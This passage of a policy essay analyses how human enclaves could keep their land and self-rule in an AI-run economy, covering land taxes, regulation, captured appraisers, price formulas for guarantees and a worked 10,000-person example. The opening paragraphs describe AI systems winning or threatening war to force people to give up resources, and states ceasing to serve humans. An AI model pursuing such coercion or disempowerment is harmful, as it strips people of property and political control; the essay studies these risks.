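Peace might not leave people with what they started with, either. In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources, and each side would have an even chance of winning. Each could expect 40 percent from fighting, so both would prefer a peaceful division that gave them more. If AI systems instead had a 95 percent chance of winning a war that destroyed only 5 percent, they could expect about 90 percent of all resources from fighting. They would then accept peace only if people kept less than 10 percent. People who had owned 30 percent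 would have to give up at least 20 to avoid a war, though a treaty might call the transfer a sale.

### Who makes the rules

In an essay from the series "Classical Liberal AGI", the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that people's entire stake in the future will depend on existing laws, contracts and property rights surviving. He wants governments to tax AI systems and pay people an income, and he thinks the systems would comply if the rules were not too onerous. He compares them to American workers with six-figure salaries, who give up roughly a fifth of their pay to support older people, mostly strangers, because paying is easier than becoming outlaws or emigrating.

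The comparison shows that productive people will support a large group that no longer works. But American pensioners can vote, and most workers expect to grow old themselves. An AI system might expect to become obsolete, as Assadi suggests, but it will never become an elderly human. It would want the law to protect savings, but not necessarily want to fund human pensions.

The first comment below the essay makes the more basic objection that a state can redistribute AI wealth to people only if they keep a lot of political influence, and that groups that lose all their economic power seem rarely, if ever, to keep it. Dwarkesh had offered the American government's continued control over Apple as evidence that old institutions can govern new kinds of power. The commenter replies that human labour has mattered throughout that period, so the government has always needed people as its power base.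 Kulveit and colleagues raise the same concern, and neither Assadi nor Salib and Goldstein fully answer it. A state could stop serving people without any AI system breaking a property law, because the state can change the law.

### Taxing owners off their land

A government normally owes compensation when it takes land, but not when it taxes the owner. If the owner can't pay the tax and the government sells the land to collect it, the owner may be left with only what remains of the sale price after the tax.

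Suppose an enclave's land is worth $1 billion, the residents have a combined income of $100 million a year, and everyone in the country pays a 1 percent tax on land. AI companies then bid for land to build on, and the value of the enclave's land doubles every five years while the residents' income stays the same.

| Year | Value of the land | Annual tax | Tax as a share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
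| 0 | $1 billion | $10 million | 10% |
| 5 | $2 billion | $20 million | 20% |
| 10 | $4 billion | $40 million | 40% |
| 15 | $8 billion | $80 million | 80% |
| 20 | $16 billion | $160 million | 160% |

Within twenty years the residents owe more in tax than they earn, even though nobody has raised the tax rate or treated them differently from anyone else. They could sell land to pay, but to cover the whole tax they would have to sell 1 percent of what they had left every year. After a century they would own about 37 percent of the original area. They would receive market value for every acre, but they would never have freely chosen to sell.

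Assadi's argument is little help here. A company that earns more as its land becomes more valuable can afford the tax, so it has no reason to fear that it will be the next to lose its land. Some economists favour land taxes because they push owners to put land to its most profitable use, but that pressure is a problem for a community that wants to use its land less profitably.

Salib and Goldstein worry about the reverse danger, that human governments might tax AI systems so heavily that the systems' property rights became almost worthless. They take some comfort from the example of foreign companies, which usually cannot vote but rarely face extortionate taxes, because such taxes would destroy the benefits of doing business with them. But that restraint protects a group only while the group contributes something. A government that gained nothing from an enclave would lose little by taxing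 it until its people left.

Tribes have already faced this problem. After Congress divided reservations into private plots, federal officials made many Indian owners' land taxable, and some lost it because they couldn't pay the taxes. The city of Sherrill began eviction proceedings over the Oneidas' unpaid property taxes before the tribe's case reached the Supreme Court.

Residents could protect themselves by owning shares in AI companies, since dividends might rise along with land prices. Dwarkesh's hopes for human wealth depend on such shares keeping their value. But people would then need the law to protect their shares as well as their land, and poorer residents might own very few.

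### Lowering the price by regulation

A government can also make land less useful without taking it. It might limit how much water or electricity an enclave could use, or require vehicles on its roads to meet a standard that only automated ones could satisfy. Such rules might have good purposes. In American law, a rule that destroys all economic use of land generally counts as a taking, but one that only lowers the land's value usually does not.

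Suppose a new rule reduces the market value of a community's land from 100 to 40. If the government later takes the land and pays 40, it has paid the full market price on the date of the taking, but the community has lost 60 without compensation.

An enclave that controls its own zoning can discourage buyers, as Prince William County did. If outsiders control the zoning, they can reduce what they will later have to pay.

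Pollution can make homes harder to sell, as in Cheshire, so a powerful neighbour may not need a new rule to lower the price of a community's property. An AI-run economy could have a similar effect on an enclave by using most of the local water or moving the last hospital away, even if nobody intended it.

Regulation is harder to challenge than an outright taking. A community can prove that someone has taken its land by pointing to the new owner, but to challenge regulation it has to show that many small decisions caused its decline. If AI systems write the rules and hold most of the data about their effects, residents may struggle even to find out which decisions harmed them.

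### Controlling the body that sets the price

The party that promises compensation often helps decide how much it owes, as Congress did at Fort Berthold. It can therefore pay less without breaking its promise.

AI systems might appraise land more accurately than people do, and could be less open to bribery. But if they are instructed to find market value, accuracy won't make up for what market value leaves out. Residents would also need to know who chose the systems' instructions and whether anyone else could check their work. Salib and Goldstein's point about courts applies here too: no contract can prevent a much stronger party from capturing the institution that enforces it.

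A captured body could also delay. Some tribes waited decades for a court to hear their claims, and delay would be much more expensive in a fast-growing economy. The table assumes that land worth 100 rises in value by 30 percent a year, while the unpaid award earns 5 percent simple interest, as in the Black Hills case.

| Delay before payment | Award with interest | Price of similar land | Share of the land the award would buy |
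|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 105 | 130 | 81% |
| 5 years | 125 | 371 | 34% |
| 10 years | 150 | 1,379 | 11% |

Growth of 30 percent is only an assumption, and land prices might rise much more slowly. But at that rate, a government could keep its promise in full after ten years and the community could still replace only a ninth of what it had lost.

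## Draft a guarantee for a human enclave and test it

If a guarantee for a human enclave sets a very high price for taking its land, perhaps ten or a hundred times what the land is worth today, the price deters a taker only while the land is worth less to them than they have to pay. In a fast-growing economy that may not be long, even if the people or AI systems running the economy always pay in full and on time.

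### How long a high price protects the land

Let P be the land's market value when both sides sign the guarantee, and suppose a taker must pay m times P. The land is worth V to the taker at first, and this value doubles every d years, so after t years it is V × 2^(t/d). Taking the land starts to pay when that figure passes mP, which happens after

t = d × log2(mP/V) years.

The logarithm is the number of doublings needed to get from V to mP. Suppose the taker first values the land at half its market value, P, and his valuation doubles every year. If the price is ten times P, his valuation must grow 20-fold to reach it, which takes 4.3 years. Raising the price to 100 times P adds only 3.3 years, because each tenfold increase in the price requires 3.3 more doublings.

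The table gives the number of years before taking pays, again starting from V = P/2.

| Price | Value doubles every year | Every 5 years | Every 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 5 | 20 |
| 10 times P | 4.3 | 22 | 86 |
| 100 times P | 7.6 | 38 | 153 |
| 1,000 times P | 11 | 55 | 219 |

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows how fast the value of an enclave's land would grow. If it doubled every 20 years, growing about 3.5 percent a year, a price of ten times P would deter a taker for most of a century. If it doubled every year, even 30 years of protection would require a price of over 500 million times P.

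Some forecasters expect growth that fast. *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, recommends Plan A, in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development. Under that plan, economic output still roughly doubles every year, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), whose podcast featured an interview with the group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo. A reader of the announcement quoted a footnote in which world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s. If the land's value to a taker grew by the same factor, a price of 100 times P would last exactly that decade.

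A reviewer in *Plan A by AI 2040* thinks these forecasts are high and guesses at growth of 30 to 60 percent a year. A price of ten times P would then last 6 to 11 years. Land might also rise in value more slowly than the economy as a whole, or faster if it is scarce.

The model probably overstates the protection in one respect, because it assumes the taker ignores future growth. With yearly doubling, after four years the land is worth 8P to him and the price is 10P. A taker who expects the land to be worth 16P a year later may well take it at once. But the doubling has to stop eventually. If the land's value to takers levelled off at 8P, a price of 10P would protect it permanently.

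A fixed multiple can also fall below the market price. Once the land is worth 16P to several bidders, a payment of 10P, ten times today's value, is less than the community could get on the open market. The drafter should therefore promise at least the fixed multiple or the market value on the date of the taking, whichever is higher.

### Letting the price follow the taker's value

A drafter could instead give the community a share of the land's value to the taker. Suppose the price is half of that value or ten times P, whichever is greater. With yearly doubling, the land is worth 128P to the taker after eight years, so the community gets 64P instead of the 10P it would have received under the fixed price.

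The community is much richer, but taking the land still becomes profitable after 4.3 years, because a taker who keeps half of a large value still gains. Only the minimum price delays him. Without it, he could acquire the land on the first day for P/4, which is half of his own valuation and a quarter of the market value.

Setting the share above 100 percent would make every taking unprofitable. But someone would have to find out what the land was worth to the taker, who knows this best and saves money by understating it. The higher share also wouldn't stop a government that wanted the enclave gone for political reasons and would accept a loss.

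Tying the price to the size of the economy works better. If the price doubles every two years while the taker's valuation doubles every year, the gap closes half as fast, and a price that starts at ten times P lasts 8.6 years. If the price grows as fast as the taker's valuation, taking never pays. This would protect ordinary land well, but a site with a rare mineral or the region's last clean river could rise in value faster than the economy grows. If that happened, the community would still have no say in whether the site was taken.

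Fines for breaking the guarantee have the same limits as the price, since a taker can add the two together. A fine of 90P on top of a payment of 10P deters him for as long as a price of 100P would.

### Whether anyone would want the land

All this assumes that someone wants the enclave's land, but an economy run by AI systems might need little land. *The Conservation Ethic in AI 2040* quotes the scenario's account of land use in 2036. Robot factories and strip mines fill uninhabited special economic zones, and most industry is moving into space. Many people live in "arcologies", huge buildings that combine homes and shops and are surrounded by nature. Everything else, 99 percent of the world, becomes historic and nature preserves, where cities such as Paris look much as they did in 2025. People who owned land inside the industrial zones are rich, including a relative of the imagined reader,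 who was paid a huge sum.

A reader commenting on the post thought AI systems would need no more than 1 percent of the planet's surface, and probably between a tenth and a ten-thousandth of that. One percent of the world's land is about 1.5 million square kilometres, more than twice the area of Texas. If the reader was right, most enclaves would never receive an offer. But the reader expected land to stay plentiful only while people could still overrule the AI systems. Also, if industry covered 1 percent of the land and its area doubled every year, it would cover all the land in less than seven years.

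In the scenario, the zones exist mainly for security. Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that the governments keep AI-driven industry in a few places so that they can monitor one another and stop anyone from making weapons there. Keeping factories out of people's neighbourhoods is a bonus. An enclave would therefore rely on an arms-control agreement made for other reasons, and would lose its protection if the agreement collapsed. The agreement may also never happen. Rodriguez and Cox report that the scenario's writers give something like Plan A a 5 to 20 percent chance.

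The post's author also asks what happens to people in the zones who refuse to sell, and "Who decides whose neighbourhood gets turned into a fulfilment centre?" These questions matter because a large payment to one relative doesn't show what happens to the neighbour who turned it down. If the market decides, the author expects the wealthiest communities to be the ones that survive. A poor enclave on a good site would be most at risk.

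Residents of a preserve could also have little self-government. Preserves need upkeep, and whoever pays for it may want to set the rules. The scenario gives these places many more tourists, so residents might keep their street but need permission to change their windows. Another commenter replied that zoning already makes most inhabited places something like preserves. The author found this reassurance odd, since the scenario puts its new buildings where zoning laws cannot block them.

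Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017) describes a more direct version of an enclave, a "libertarian utopia" in which some land is set aside as human-only zones. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises the arrangement as peaceful coexistence among humans, cyborgs, uploads (human minds running on computers) and superintelligences, "thanks to property rights". These rights would protect each owner from having to sell, which a promise of compensation does not do. But if the owners are free to sell, a buyer could still empty a human-only zone one house at a time, as in the example of the 100-household village.

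### Comparing the clauses

A drafter who wants to protect more than the price has several clauses to choose from.

| Clause | What it secures | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community veto | Nobody may take the land unless the community agrees | Some valuable projects never happen | The taker bribes the council or cuts off supplies |
| Ban on sale | Land for members who are not yet born | Members cannot sell land or borrow against it | Lawmakers lift the ban, or everyone moves away |
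| Supermajority vote with a waiting period | Time to reconsider, and protection from a narrow majority | A minority can block an offer that most people want | The taker brings in new voters or persuades opponents to leave |
| Replacement land with jurisdiction | A territory where the community's law still applies | Someone has to keep suitable land available | The land is poor, or the jurisdiction never arrives |
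| Share of the taker's gain | An income that grows with the project | Some worthwhile projects become unprofitable | The taker hides the profits |
| Cap on total land taken | Most of the territory, however many takings there are | Large projects have to go elsewhere | The taker picks the harbour or the only spring |
| Outside court | A judge whom the taker did not appoint | Legal fees, and rulings the community may dislike | Nobody enforces its orders |

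The veto is the most important of these because only the veto and the ban on sale let the community stop a taking by refusing it, and a ban would also prevent the community from selling if it wanted to. But a veto held by a small council is cheap to buy. Suppose a taker expects to gain $10 billion and needs the votes of eight of fifteen councillors. He could secretly pay each of the eight $100 million and still keep $9.2 billion. Bribing thousands of voters would be harder to hide, so the council should not be able to approve a taking without a general vote.

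It is not clear how often voters would refuse a very good offer. In the scenario, the United States and China each build data centres in a third country, where the rival could easily seize them if the agreement failed, and China builds its data centres in Canada. Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes a critic, Kyle Corbitt, who could not imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres "no matter how good the economics are". Mowshowitz did not think getting their acceptance would be especially hard if the economics worked out. If he is right about most communities, a veto mainly raises the price, and it gives lasting protection only if enough people would refuse any amount.

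A waiting period helps people resist a rushed decision, but if the land's value to the taker doubles every year, it will quadruple during a two-year wait between agreeing to a price and confirming it. The community should therefore be free to renegotiate at the second vote. Voters should also be required to have lived there for a minimum period, perhaps ten years, so that a taker cannot pay people to move in and vote.

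Maine's promise of replacement land is a useful model, but new land is little help if people cannot earn a living there. In 2013, authorities in Myanmar moved 68 households to make way for a special economic zone at Thilawa, near Yangon. They offered each family a home a few miles away, or a plot and money to build on it, along with well-paid factory jobs. Six years later, *Land Lost Families Uprooted Myanmar Pushes Industrial Zones*, in The Irrawaddy, reported that people who had moved said they earned less than before, and that many families had sold their homes and left. A guarantee should require working services and a source of income before anyone has to move. It could also keep the new land in common ownership, so that families who leave do not break up the settlement.

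Replacement land also has to be available when the community needs it. If all land is becoming more valuable, a second territory may be unaffordable after ten years. The founders should therefore reserve one when they sign the guarantee and give it the same legal protection as the first. This roughly doubles the land they need and leaves much of it empty, possibly forever. They could reduce the cost by using the reserve for farming or forestry in the meantime.

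In the scenario described in *A Short Summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, countries that host data centres receive money, jobs and a share in the new AI economy. An enclave could ask for the same. A share of revenue is safer than a share of profit, because a company can reduce its reported profit by overpaying another company it owns. However, members who expect a large share may be more eager to give up the land, so this clause can weaken a veto.

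The guarantee should cap the total land taken at a percentage of the original area. If it instead lets outsiders take 5 percent of the remaining land every ten years, the community will have about 60 percent of its territory after a century and will keep losing more. A total cap of 5 percent would leave it 95 percent. The drafter should also list places that nobody may take, because losing even 1 percent of the land could make the rest uninhabitable if that 1 percent includes the water supply.

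An outside court needs a way to enforce its decisions, as the Yakye Axa and Sawhoyamaxa learned when Paraguay missed its deadlines. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* similarly objects that the scenario lets governments destroy each other's AI hardware if the agreement fails but has no procedure for settling smaller disputes. A threat that drastic wouldn't help in a dispute over one valley, because nobody would carry it out. An enclave would be better off with a court that could freeze the taker's assets abroad or stop the buyer from registering title. Either remedy would need other countries or institutions to cooperate.

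### An enclave of 10,000 people

A hypothetical enclave of 10,000 people, 8,000 of them adults, shows how the clauses work together. When the founders sign the guarantee, the enclave's land has a market value of $1 billion and is worth $500 million to a robotics company. Its value to the company doubles every year, as in the earlier model.

In the payment version of the guarantee, the company may take the land if it pays $10 billion, ten times the land's original value, divided equally among the residents. Everyone can work out roughly when the company will do this, so banks stop offering 20-year mortgages and some young families leave early. In the fifth year the land is worth $16 billion to the company, which pays the $10 billion and makes $6 billion.

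Each resident receives $1 million, so a family of four receives $4 million and may be delighted. But suppose half the residents want to rebuild the enclave together, and similar land now costs $16 billion. Their combined $5 billion would buy 31 percent as much land as they had before, or 16 percent if they need another year to organise. They would also own the land as ordinary property under the surrounding country's law, as the Oneidas did before the federal government took their land into trust.

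In the consent version, the community owns the land in common, members own their houses, and nobody may individually sell land to an outsider. Selling the territory requires approval from three-quarters of the adults, or 6,000 people, in two secret votes two years apart. The founders have also reserved a second territory, and an outside court can stop construction.

In the fifth year the company offers $12 billion, or $1.2 million for each resident. Sixty-five percent of the adults, or 5,200 people, vote yes, but the sale fails. The land stays under the community's own rules, but most of the adults don't get money they wanted. The enclave can buy the houses of those who leave, but it can't pay each of them anything close to $1.2 million.

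The company returns in the eighth year, when the land is worth $128 billion to it, and offers $60 billion. This time 80 percent accept. By the second vote, two years later, the land is worth $512 billion to the company. The community renegotiates and gets $200 billion, or $20 million each, and 77 percent vote yes.

| Year | Value to the company | Payment version | Consent version |
|---|---|---|---|
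| 0 | $0.5 billion | Enclave begins | Enclave begins |
| 5 | $16 billion | Company takes the land for $10 billion | 65 percent accept $12 billion, so the sale fails |
| 8 | $128 billion | Residents have dispersed | 80 percent accept $60 billion in the first vote |
| 10 | $512 billion | Residents have dispersed | 77 percent accept $200 billion in the second vote |

The enclave gives up its original land under both versions. If three-quarters of the adults would have accepted $60 billion all along, the company could have afforded that price after 6.9 years, by the same formula, compared with 4.3 years for the $10 billion price. The veto would then delay a possible deal by less than three years, and the waiting period would add two more. If more than 2,000 adults had been unwilling to sell at any price, the veto would have held indefinitely.

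The consent version still leaves the community much better off. Because it could refuse the sale, it could insist that the company provide houses, a clinic and work in the second territory before anyone moved. Members who want to stay together can go there and keep their own laws, council and veto over the next sale, while others can take their money and leave. But 1,840 adults voted against the sale and lost their homes anyway. Having the same legal rights 50 miles away may not comfort someone whose parents are buried on the old land.

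The voters' incomes could affect the outcome more than the exact voting rules do. Alexander describes the scenario's "citizen's dividend" as reaching $1.6 million per person a year by 2035. Someone with that income could easily refuse an offer of $1.2 million, which is only nine months' income, but a resident with no income would find the same offer very hard to refuse. A drafter might therefore protect the enclave better by securing its residents an independent income than by raising the price of their land. But if the company or its government also paid the dividend, it could threaten to stop paying until the enclave agreed to sell.
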